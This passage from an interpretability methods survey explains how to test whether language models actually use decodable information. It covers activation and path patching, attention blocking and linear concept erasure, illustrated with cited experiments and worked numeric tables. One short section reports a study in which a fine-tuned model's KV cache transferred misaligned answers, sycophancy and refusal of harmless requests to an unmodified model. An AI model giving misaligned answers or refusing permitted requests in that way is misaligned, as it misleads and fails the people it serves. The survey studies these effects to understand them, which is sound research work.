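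The noun's grammatical number was almost perfectly decodable at the noun in every layer. Lasri and colleagues erased it one layer at a time, using the method from *Amnesic Probing*. Erasing it at the noun made the model worse at predicting the verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the gap where the verb belongs hurt prediction only after layer 9. The model had evidently moved the information from the noun to the gap by then, and the copy still at the noun in the last layers no longer affected the prediction.

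As a control, Lasri and colleagues also removed from the noun the directions that encode number in verbs, which differ from those for nouns. This did not harm agreement, so general damage is unlikely to explain the harm from removing the noun directions. The model therefore depends on the number encoded in the noun directions at the noun, and only in the earlier layers.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar leftover in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and keeps a state for each patch and for an extra token called CLS. The final CLS state determines the answer. Huang and Chang copied states between images with different counts and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

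In the final layers, linear probes could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a single patch that contained an object, but replacing the states of such patches had no effect. The architecture guarantees this result for the output of the last layer, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. In the layers just before it, attention could still have carried information from the patches to the CLS token, so the lack of an effect there is an empirical finding.

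The middle layers showed the reverse mismatch. Probes on object patches still predicted the count poorly at these layers, but copying object A's state from an image of A and B into an image of A alone changed the model's count from 1 to 2. A looked the same in both images, so its state must have carried information about the rest of the image.

Weak decodability therefore doesn't prove that a state is unimportant. It is less clear whether the model used the count in these patches. When the source image had three objects, copying the state of one of them raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the patch seems to carry partial information about other objects. The experiment replaced whole states, so it shows that the location matters but doesn't identify the value responsible. The probes may also have underestimated what the states contained, because each had about 750 training images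 for ten possible counts and 768 dimensions.

### Redundant copies

If several copies of a property are each enough to produce the output, changing one of them may have no effect. Mueller argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes. In the majority vote from the table, reversing one copy leaves the answer at y, while reversing any two changes it to −y. The definition of use has to apply to groups of places as well as to single ones, because here the set of copies meets it even though no single copy does.

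The choice of intervention also affects whether a test detects a redundant copy. Suppose there are only two copies, a and b, and the model's score is their sum, limited to the range from −1 to 1. With both copies intact, the sum is 2y and the score is y. Erasing one copy leaves a sum of y, so the score doesn't change. Reversing one copy makes the sum 0, so the score no longer favors either answer. Substituting the opposite value can therefore detect a copy that erasure misses. Erasure alone may also show no effect because of self-repair.

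Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the noun in BERT to see how its number reaches the gap, and found redundancy across both layers and routes. Blocking attention in any single layer had practically no effect. Blocking attention from the gap to the noun over layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and stopping all tokens from attending to the noun in layers 2 to 8 lowered it by up to about 40 points. Other words evidently pick up the noun's number and pass it on, so testing one layer or one route at a time would have underestimated how much the noun's number matters.

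The base-digit models show a milder version of this. Replacing what the output positions read from D's position turned 68% of answers into the donor's when done in layer 1 alone, and nearly all of them when done in every layer. The share for layer 1 alone ranged from 43% to 81% across the three models, although they had the same design and were almost equally accurate.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing their spatial direction from layers 0 to 7 of Emu3 hurt the same tasks, to similar degrees, as removing it from layers 24 to 31. They suspect that the model holds redundant copies of spatial information, but if the copies were fully redundant, removing either one should do little harm. Partial redundancy, or two stages of one process, would explain the result at least as well. The effect in the late layers also disappeared when they computed the direction from real images instead of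 random image tokens.

### Why links do not add up to a chain

Mueller points out that it is a fallacy to infer that a model uses an early representation to produce its output just because the representation affects a later state and that state affects the output. For example, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

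Transformers can behave in the same way, since some layers cancel what earlier ones write. Suppose layer 1 writes a value a, layer 2 reads it and writes −a, and the answer depends on the sum of everything in the residual stream. Layer 2's write depends on a, and the answer depends on that write, because without it a would remain in the sum. But changing a in layer 1 doesn't affect the answer, since layer 2 cancels whatever layer 1 writes. A probe on layer 2's write decodes a perfectly, and ablating that write changes the answer, so the two findings together would wrongly suggest that the answer depends on a.

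The inference is safe if every causal path from the early state to the output passes through the later one, and if changes to the early state can give the later one every value it may take. Mueller suggests that a whole residual vector could be such a bottleneck, but sees no reason to expect this of single neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features. For Bloom levels, the experiment has to change the early estimate and check whether the text changes, because it would not be enough to show that the early estimate affects a later one and that the later one affects the text.

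### A short window within a long plateau

Changing a property at one position can affect the output only if a later layer reads the property there before another layer overwrites it. Suppose probes succeed from layer 4 to layer 32, but layer 12 derives the property again and overwrites the old value, and only layer 18 reads it. Then only a change made after layer 12 and before layer 18 can affect the output.

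| State changed after layer | Probe accuracy | Does the change reach the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 11 | High | No, because layer 12 overwrites it |
| 12 to 17 | High | Yes, through layer 18 |
| 18 to 32 | High | No, because layer 18 has already read the old value |

The plateau covers 29 layers, and the property affects generation in six of them. Without the overwriting in layer 12, this range would start at layer 4. An effect at the onset layer is therefore also evidence that the property is preserved, at least up to the layer that reads it.

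In BERT, changing the noun's representation affects the output from the first layer until around layer 8. In the counting model, probes on the CLS token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's state from another image changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving new information from the patches into the CLS token in the middle layers, which would override the copied count. They call this interpretation preliminary. Changing the CLS token and the patches together would test it.

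The base-digit models also read D in early layers. Blocking attention from the output positions to D's position in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy to 91%, and blocking it in layers 1 to 9 lowered accuracy to 35%. The quotient was still highly decodable at D's position in later layers, although the model made little further use of any information there.

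Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell route prompts from Boolean prompts in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images, and accuracy was 100% at every layer. They then removed the direction between images and text at one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the route questions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the Boolean task by 5.6 points. Route accuracy fell by about 21 points when they removed the direction at layer 6 or 7, and by at most 6 points when they removed it at any of layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had no effect.

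The probe detects which task a prompt belongs to, probably from its vocabulary, while the ablation removes a contrast between text and images, so the comparison between them is less direct than it looks. Probes limited to the ablated direction make a fairer comparison. They averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6 and 98% over layers 7 to 15, then dropped to 68%. The tasks were therefore easy to tell apart even along the causal direction, in layers where removing it had little effect. But random directions did almost as well, so this accuracy also owes much to the difference in vocabulary.

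The drop in accuracy at layer 5 also probably doesn't come from the model simply losing track of the path. The route questions ask whether a path returns to its start, so a model that had lost track could guess and be right about half the time. Chameleon-7B scored 42% before the ablation and about 14% after it. That is too low for guessing, so the model must have given systematically wrong answers or failed to give valid ones. The experiment shows that the model's behaviour depends on this direction in a few early layers, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents position along the route.

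If the Bloom levels had a window of this kind, the model would use them in only part of the plateau. Intervening at layer 25 of Llama might then change nothing even though the level shapes the answer through layer 15, and an effect at layer 15 would not show that the copy at layer 25 has any effect.

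## Patching whole activations and single routes

Repeating activation patching at every layer can show where a state still affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Ablating a state damages everything it encodes, while patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. The patched-in state also comes from a real run, so it tends to disturb the model less.

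### The procedure

The method copies an activation from a source prompt into a target prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on the target prompt and record the output. The model answers "Rome".
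3. Run it on the target prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one, for instance the state after layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for other layers and positions.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match, and should differ only in the property under study. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language. For Bloom levels, "List the causes of the French Revolution" and "Rank the causes of the French Revolution" share a topic and a form, but a patch between them traces the verb as well as the level.

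Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect with a logit difference. Logits are the next-token scores before softmax, and the difference LD is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the target's answer. The normalised effect is

effect = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD source − LD target)

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the source run's preference. With invented numbers:

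| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Target | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Patched | 14 | 11.75 | 2.25 |

The effect is (2.25 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.75.

Probability would measure contributions less evenly. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and four patches each add 1.75 to LD, taking it from −3 to 4. The probability of "Paris" rises from 5% to 22%, 62%, 90% and 98%, so the same contribution can add anywhere from 8 to 40 points. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has such an attention head for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda missed it when they measured probability, because the altered prompt had already lowered the right name's probability to 3%, so it could barely fall further.

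The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that only damages the model until both answers score the same gives an LD of 0, which in the example counts as an effect of 0.43 even though the patch added no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores as well.

Some earlier studies made the second prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings instead of replacing words. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did on the same factual task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name normally give it an attention weight of 0.58, but under noise they give the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

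A patch also needs controls, because inserting activations from any other prompt might disturb the output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with one from a source prompt that follows the same rule with different random tokens, and with one applied to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. For Bloom levels, a useful control would be a patch from a question on a different topic but at the same level as the target. If this patch changed the style of the answer as much as a patch from a question at another level, the difference in level could not explain the change.

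### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can copy an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, or from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the first patch restores the right answer, the activation's clean value was sufficient for that answer in that context. If the second patch breaks the answer, the clean value was necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits that neither result implies the other. In each, the output depends on components A and B.

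| The right answer requires | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

Redundant copies of a Bloom level would behave like the second row. In real models, the backup is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from McGrath and colleagues that backup compensates for about 70% of the original effect, leaving about 30% visible.

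An unchanged output after patching doesn't establish that the information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, draws that conclusion. As the table shows, the patched state may hold one of two copies of the information, or it may affect the output only in combination with another state that is still corrupted. Information from the state may also have reached other positions before the patch.

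A successful restoration is also easy to overinterpret. A state saved after layer 20 of the clean run contains what all of the first 20 layers computed, so patching it in can restore the answer even if layer 5 did the decisive computation and layer 20 did nothing.

For a pair like Paris and Rome, the two patching directions are less distinct, since restoring one answer means corrupting the other. If the dataset contains every pair in both orders, the two directions give the same average effect. They differ when the corrupted prompt lacks the relevant information, as when an unrelated name replaces the repeated one.

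### What a layer sweep locates

The main risk of error in claims about a plateau comes from patching the last layers. Replacing the whole state at the final position in the last layer gives exactly the source's next-token scores, whatever property a probe reads from that state. Patching a few layers earlier usually gives much the same result because little computation remains. Suppose a probe decodes the Bloom level from layer 4 to layer 32, and patching the final position changes the answer from layer 25 on. The overlap is not evidence that the Bloom level changed the answer, because the patch also replaced the topic, the phrasing and the predicted next word.

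In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the residual stream for "What language is spoken in France?" with the one for "What is the capital of Australia?" at every token position. The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they patched, and its output probabilities exactly matched those from the unpatched Australia prompt. A second model, with 24 layers, also gave an exact match every time. The match is guaranteed because the patch leaves nothing of the France prompt for later layers to use. Qasim and colleagues rightly conclude that the residual stream holds everything the remaining layers need. But because the result is the same at every layer, it doesn't show where the model computes the capital.

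A sweep limited to the positions that predict the answer is more informative, because later layers can still read the rest of the target prompt. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, ran one in 2026 on Qwen 2.5 7B as it multiplied numbers. He was replying to an experimenter who had tried to read the model's method from its state at layer 20 of 28, using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained to turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. The text typically described a different multiplication problem, and the relevant digit of that problem's stated answer matched Qwen's digit in 90.5% of cases. But when the experimenter edited the digit in the text and patched the resulting activation into Qwen, the model wrote the new digit only about 5% of the time.

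Batson used prompts such as "For example 7x24=168". The model writes one digit per token, so the state at "=" predicts the 1, the state at "1" predicts the 6, and the state at "6" predicts the 8. Batson patched these positions with three kinds of replacement:

- the states from one other problem
- the average states over all problems with a particular answer
- the average states over all problems with a particular digit in a particular place

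With all three, the probability of the patched-in answer was very low at layer 20, rose from layer 22, and levelled off by layer 24.

The original experimenter then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the digit. The layer 20 probe was right 50.8% of the time and had the right digit among its top three predictions 90% of the time. Batson pointed out that the layer 5 probe was about as confident, though the model had almost certainly not done the multiplication by then. Batson suspects that attention had already brought in information about the problem, and that the probe could compute part of the answer from it before the model's MLPs did.

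The patch's failure at layer 20 is more informative than its success at layer 24. At layer 20, the patch replaced everything in those states, including whatever the probe read, and the model still rarely gave the new answer. Either the model had not yet computed the digit, or later layers overwrote it using the factors, which attention could still read from the prompt. In both cases, the value the probe decoded did not determine the output. The success at layer 24 shows only that the answer was determined by then. The averaged replacements somewhat narrow down which information in the states matters, because averaging removes most of what is specific to one pair of factors. But any state that determines the next digit has to encode that digit, so this result doesn't show how the model got it.

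A better design makes different variables lead to different answers. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave models a short text followed by a request, for example a story and a question about its city or its main character. They copied the final position's state from one prompt to another that differed in both parts. If the source asks for the city of one story and the target asks for the main character of another, three answers are informative:

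| Answer after patching | What the patch changed | Layers in Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| The target story's main character | Nothing | Before 13 |
| The target story's city | The request | 15 and 16 |
| The source story's city | The whole answer | After 27 |

When patched at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's question about the target's story as accurately as an unpatched model answers an ordinary prompt. Neither prompt alone would produce this answer, so the patch can't have copied over a finished one. The patched state must have held the request in a form that later layers could apply to a new story. When patched after layer 27, the model gave the source's answer, which is the problem described above.

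The pattern appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It also held when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so wording and order alone are unlikely to explain it. The sharp change between layers 14 and 15 probably marks where attention brings the request to the final position. Variengien and Winsor think the model had largely computed the request at the question's tokens by then.

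The same design would suit Bloom levels. The source prompt could ask for an evaluation of a theory about volcanoes, and the target prompt for a list of facts about the French Revolution. If the patched model evaluates claims about the French Revolution, the patched state carried something like the level separately from the topic. If it writes about volcanoes, the patch transferred the topic too. Even the first result wouldn't show that the probe direction caused the change, because the patch replaces every other direction as well.

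### Testing who reads the state

Patching a state changes the input to every later component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to limit the change to the route between a sender and a receiver. They save the sender's output from the source run and use it to compute only the receiver's input in the target run. Other attention heads between the sender and receiver keep their values from the target run, and the layers after the receiver run normally.

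Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the output in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They first made the final scores the receiver and found a few late heads that directly raise the correct name's score. They then made those heads' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that make them attend less to the repeated name. Patching the earlier heads' whole output would also have changed the answer, but would not have shown that the effect runs through the later heads' queries.

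Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers that each add a write to the input x. Its output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The input appears four times, once for each route to the output. Path patching gives every occurrence its own copy:

x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

Changing only x₃ tests whether layer 2 uses what layer 1 wrote. Changing only x₁ tests whether what layer 1 wrote affects the output without passing through layer 2. For a property with a plateau, the first test checks whether a later layer reads the early write, and the second checks whether that write, left in place, affects the output directly.

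In their main experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that induction heads read both a token's original embedding and a re-encoded copy of it. Induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan" has appeared once, for example, they help the model complete a later "N" with "athan". Using a two-layer model without MLPs, the researchers tested whether these heads get the token to copy only from its original embedding, which the residual stream carries to layer 2 unchanged. This route explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on prediction error. Adding routes through first-layer heads, which can write a transformed copy of the token at the same position, raised the figure to 86.2%.

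Attention blocking is a coarser test of which positions read a state. It sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity before the softmax, so that attention weight becomes zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* on about 1,200 factual prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the final position from reading the subject (here, "Beats Music") over a window of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 model and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

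Blocking connections shows where information moves, not where the model stores it, as Geva and colleagues stress. In its experiments, *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found this movement in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts. Blocking removes everything that travels along a connection, so it can't identify which property matters. As a control, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers.

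Effects measured one place at a time don't always hold when another place changes too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why ordinary patching can miss this. When researchers patch an early component A, a later component B recomputes its output. When they patch B, A keeps its normal value. Neither experiment shows what B contributes once A has changed. To find out, they measure the output y for all four combinations of old and new values:

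change in B's effect = [y(A new, B new) − y(A new, B old)] − [y(A old, B new) − y(A old, B old)]

Suppose A and B each hold a copy that is enough on its own to produce the right answer, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Corrupting B has no effect while A is intact, but it makes the answer wrong if A is already corrupted. The formula then gives (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1.

Such interactions can be small. Kadu and colleagues tested a connection that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small between a head that steers attention away from the repeated name and a head that copies the correct name. Changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts also met the size criteria set in advance, though Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads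 was inconclusive. Measuring one place at a time worked well for this connection, but it is more likely to fail for a property with several copies along a plateau.

### Patching a whole answer

A Bloom level may shape an entire answer without changing its first word, so a logit difference for one token could miss its effect. Patching a prompt position can reveal effects on later tokens too, because the patch also changes the keys and values that later layers compute at that position. The model caches these, so every generated token can attend to them.

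The patch must act only while the model processes the prompt. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) points out that the patching code also runs at each later generation step, so without a check it would insert the saved prompt activation at every new token. The resulting text would reflect hundreds of interventions instead of one.

Researchers can also replace the cached keys and values directly. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested this between three open models and their fine-tuned versions, which covered 12 tasks. The researchers gave both versions the same prompt, let one generate using the other's cache, and sampled 20 answers per prompt. They replaced the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer.

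The fine-tuned model's cache was usually enough to make an unmodified model answer in German or refuse harmless requests, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost these behaviors when it used the unmodified model's cache. Skills such as extracting structured data mostly did not transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The unmodified model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, and never without it.

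Including the last prompt token in the patch made a substantial difference for tendencies such as misalignment and sycophancy. Even with that token patched, the first word of the answer came from the receiving model's own scores, so the extra effect must have come from later tokens attending to the patched keys and values. The Bloom probes also use the last prompt token, so this result makes it plausible that the token's state matters beyond the first word. It doesn't show that the Bloom level matters, because the cache carries everything that fine-tuning changed at that position.

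A similar experiment on Bloom levels could keep the target question's cache and first-word scores but replace the final token's keys and values with those from a question at another level. Blind graders could judge the level and topic of the full answers, and should also check that the text makes sense. Loos and Eberle found that patching generally left answers coherent, but in one condition 17% to 41% of them collapsed into repetition.

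Another option is to patch the newly generated tokens. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled answers from the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, selected prompts that led to correct answers in some runs and false ones in others, and copied the state at the first generated token from a correct run into a false one. At the best layer, this corrected 33.3% of answers, compared with 10.4% from resampling alone and 12.5% from using a state from a different prompt. Copying in the other direction made 87.5% of correct answers false at the best layer.

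Akarlar concludes that errors are easy to trigger and hard to escape, but the evidence is weak. Each rate comes from only 24 trials, and patching layer 20 at the first generated token corrected 29.2% of answers in one sweep but 12.5% in another. Akarlar also compares the rates for both patching directions with the 10.4% of unpatched answers that were correct. The 87.5% should instead be compared with the share of unpatched answers that were false, which could already be high because the model so rarely gets these prompts right.

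## Erasing or swapping only the decoded direction

Patching a whole state cannot show which part of its content changed the output. A narrower test changes the state only along the direction from which a probe decodes the property. If the property is a Bloom level, this would ideally leave the topic, phrasing and predicted next word unchanged.

### Two formulas

Let v be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v · h is then the coordinate of the state h along v. Erasing the direction sets this coordinate to zero:

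h erased = h − (v · h) v

Swapping replaces it with the coordinate from another run, whose state is h′:

h swapped = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

This second operation is subspace patching with a single direction. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 5) and h′ = (10, −5):

| State | Vector | Coordinate along v | Coordinate at right angles to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, h | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Source, h′ | (10, −5) | 2 | 11 |
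| Erased | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

For several directions, V is a matrix whose columns are the directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. Erasing them gives h − VVᵀh, and swapping them gives h + VVᵀ(h′ − h). The averages of the six Bloom levels can differ in up to five dimensions, so fully swapping the level may need five directions.

Setting the coordinate to zero can favour one class over the other. Suppose the coordinate is about 7 for singular subjects and about 2 for plural ones. A value of 0 is then even further from the singular average than real plurals are, so every subject looks strongly plural. Setting the coordinate to 4.5, halfway between the two averages, favours neither class. A swap avoids this problem because it uses a value the model produced for a real input, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the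 state.

### Removing every linear trace

Projecting out one probe direction often leaves the property decodable. Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example shows why. The classes differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) because the second channel helps cancel noise. Projecting out (1, 2) leaves the class averages 89% as far apart as before. A new probe trained on the remaining state is 90% accurate, compared with 99% for the original probe.

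Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, trains another on what remains, and stops when no classifier does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. In the two-channel example, the second round removes the only dimension left, which erases everything else along with the property.

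Other methods work from the class averages instead. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss, such as logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the class averages are equal. Mean projection makes them equal by projecting out the difference between them. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes them equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the states. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, with overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its formula is

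h erased = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how far the class has moved this state along δ, allowing for correlated noise. The formula is closed-form, so it needs only averages and covariances, not repeated training.

| Method | What remains of (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction projected out once | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | 90% | 0.53 |
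| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.42 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 50% | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 50% | 2.67 |

LEACE fills the first channel with −2x₂, the best estimate of that channel's noise given the second channel. The difference between the methods grows with the number of rounds INLP needs, since each round also removes unrelated content. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that mean projection and LEACE both remove information in a more targeted way than INLP.

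### Erasing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* tested which properties BERT relies on to predict words. The researchers used INLP to erase six grammatical or semantic properties from BERT's final states, then measured how well the model still predicted words. The unmodified model was right about 94% of the time because the words were visible in its input. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

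| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
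| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not track a property's importance to the task. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87), but this is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been significant. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, since probes decoded them far above the baseline, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction.

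The drops are hard to compare because INLP removed very different numbers of directions. Erasing dependency relations caused a drop of 87 points, but BERT's states have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions caused almost as large a drop. The result for coarse part of speech is much clearer, with a drop of 32 points compared with 4 for the control.

The errors were also what one would expect from a model that had lost part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that masked each word, erasure lowered accuracy by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by only 9 for nouns. Predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" changed to "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger classed as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. This comes close to meeting Harding's definition,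 under which the output must change in a way that matches the lost information.

To check whether erasing a property had also removed other information, the researchers gave the model the erased labels back as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for dependency relations, so erasing dependency relations had removed other information too. The recovery to 97% doesn't prove that the other erasure removed only part of speech, because a retrained layer can use the labels to make up for other losses.

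The most relevant result for a flat probe-accuracy curve comes from erasing coarse part of speech at one layer at a time. With the words visible, probes decoded it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Erasing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where word prediction fell by 41 points, and at some layers erasing it improved word prediction. A property that stays decodable across many layers can therefore matter much more at one layer than at others, at least by this measure.

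### When erasure misses a property the model uses

BERT's later layers recovered most of the part-of-speech signal after an early erasure, so the small effects of erasing it in early layers don't show that the early copy was unimportant. The model may have used the property throughout and rebuilt it after the erasure. Erasing the property at every later layer as well would test this, but doing so causes more damage overall, so the test needs a control that removes random directions at the same layers.

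Linear erasure can also leave the property in a form that no linear probe detects. Suppose a state is (y, a, ay), where y is the label and a is +1 or −1 at random, independent of y. A linear probe decodes y from the first coordinate. Mean projection and LEACE both set that coordinate to zero, leaving (0, a, ay). The class averages are now equal and a new linear probe gets 50% accuracy, but multiplying the last two coordinates still gives y.

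After a perfect linear erasure, an MLP can still recover the label y with two neurons. Let s = a + ay, where a and y are each 1 or −1, so s is 2a if y = 1 and 0 if y = −1. One neuron computes max(0, s) and the other computes max(0, −s). Their sum is 2 for y = 1 and 0 for y = −1. If the next layer does this, the output stays correct, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use y.

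Incomplete erasure does not undermine Lasri and colleagues' result for BERT, where erasing the noun's number harmed agreement in the early layers, because even a partial erasure can have a clear effect. If erasure has no effect, a further check is needed, ideally with a nonlinear probe on the erased state, to see whether the information is still there.

### Completeness and selectivity

The effect of an erasure or swap on the output is evidence about the property only if the intervention is complete, meaning it fully removes or replaces the property, and selective, meaning it changes nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured completeness and selectivity with validation probes trained on separate data from the probes used for the intervention.

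Their measures rest on the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a property with k values:

- completeness of a swap = 1 − distance from certainty in the new value
- completeness of an erasure = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance from a uniform distribution
- selectivity = 1 − distance between the probe's predictions for another property before and after, divided by the largest distance possible

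Suppose that after a swap from singular to plural, a validation probe assigns plural a probability of 80%, so the swap's completeness is 0.8. An erasure that left the same probabilities of 80% and 20% would be 0.3 away from an even split, so its completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the swap also lowers the probability a second probe assigns to another property from 90% to 60%, its selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.73 for this swap. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete, so its reliability is close to zero.

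They tested six methods on verb agreement. The target property was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb, as in "the boy with the keys". Three of the methods represent the main types:

- INLP erases the property linearly.
- AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to move the state to the other side of their boundaries, which makes it a linear way of replacing the value.
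- FGSM trains a small nonlinear probe and takes a limited step in whichever direction most changes its prediction.

Each method has a strength setting. The scores below are for the final layer, at the setting with the highest reliability.

| Model | INLP | AlterRep | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
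| Pythia-6.9B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Stronger settings made every method more complete and less selective. The two linear erasure methods tended to be much more selective than complete, so they typically leave some of the property behind. The nonlinear methods lost little selectivity as they became more complete, and they were the most reliable in every model except BERT, where AlterRep did better in the last three layers. More complete interventions also had larger effects on the choice of verb. A weak effect from INLP may therefore mean that the erasure was incomplete rather than that the model doesn't use the property.

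Replacing a value with AlterRep was more reliable than erasing it with INLP in BERT and GPT-2, but less reliable in all three Pythia models, so the scores don't support a general preference for replacement. The advantage of nonlinear methods over linear ones is more consistent. It could mean that the models encode number partly in a nonlinear form, as Canby and colleagues suggest for the intermediate layers. They got similar results when they repeated the layer-by-layer comparison with linear validation probes, so the advantage isn't just due to nonlinear probes favouring nonlinear methods.

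High scores leave some doubt about what the nonlinear methods do. FGSM is a standard way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier. Such changes often fool other classifiers trained on the same task, and here they could also fool the validation probes and the model's own output layer. The probes might then classify a state as plural, and the model might produce a plural verb, even if the state doesn't resemble those that real plural sentences produce. Selectivity also depends on which other properties researchers test, and this experiment tested only one.

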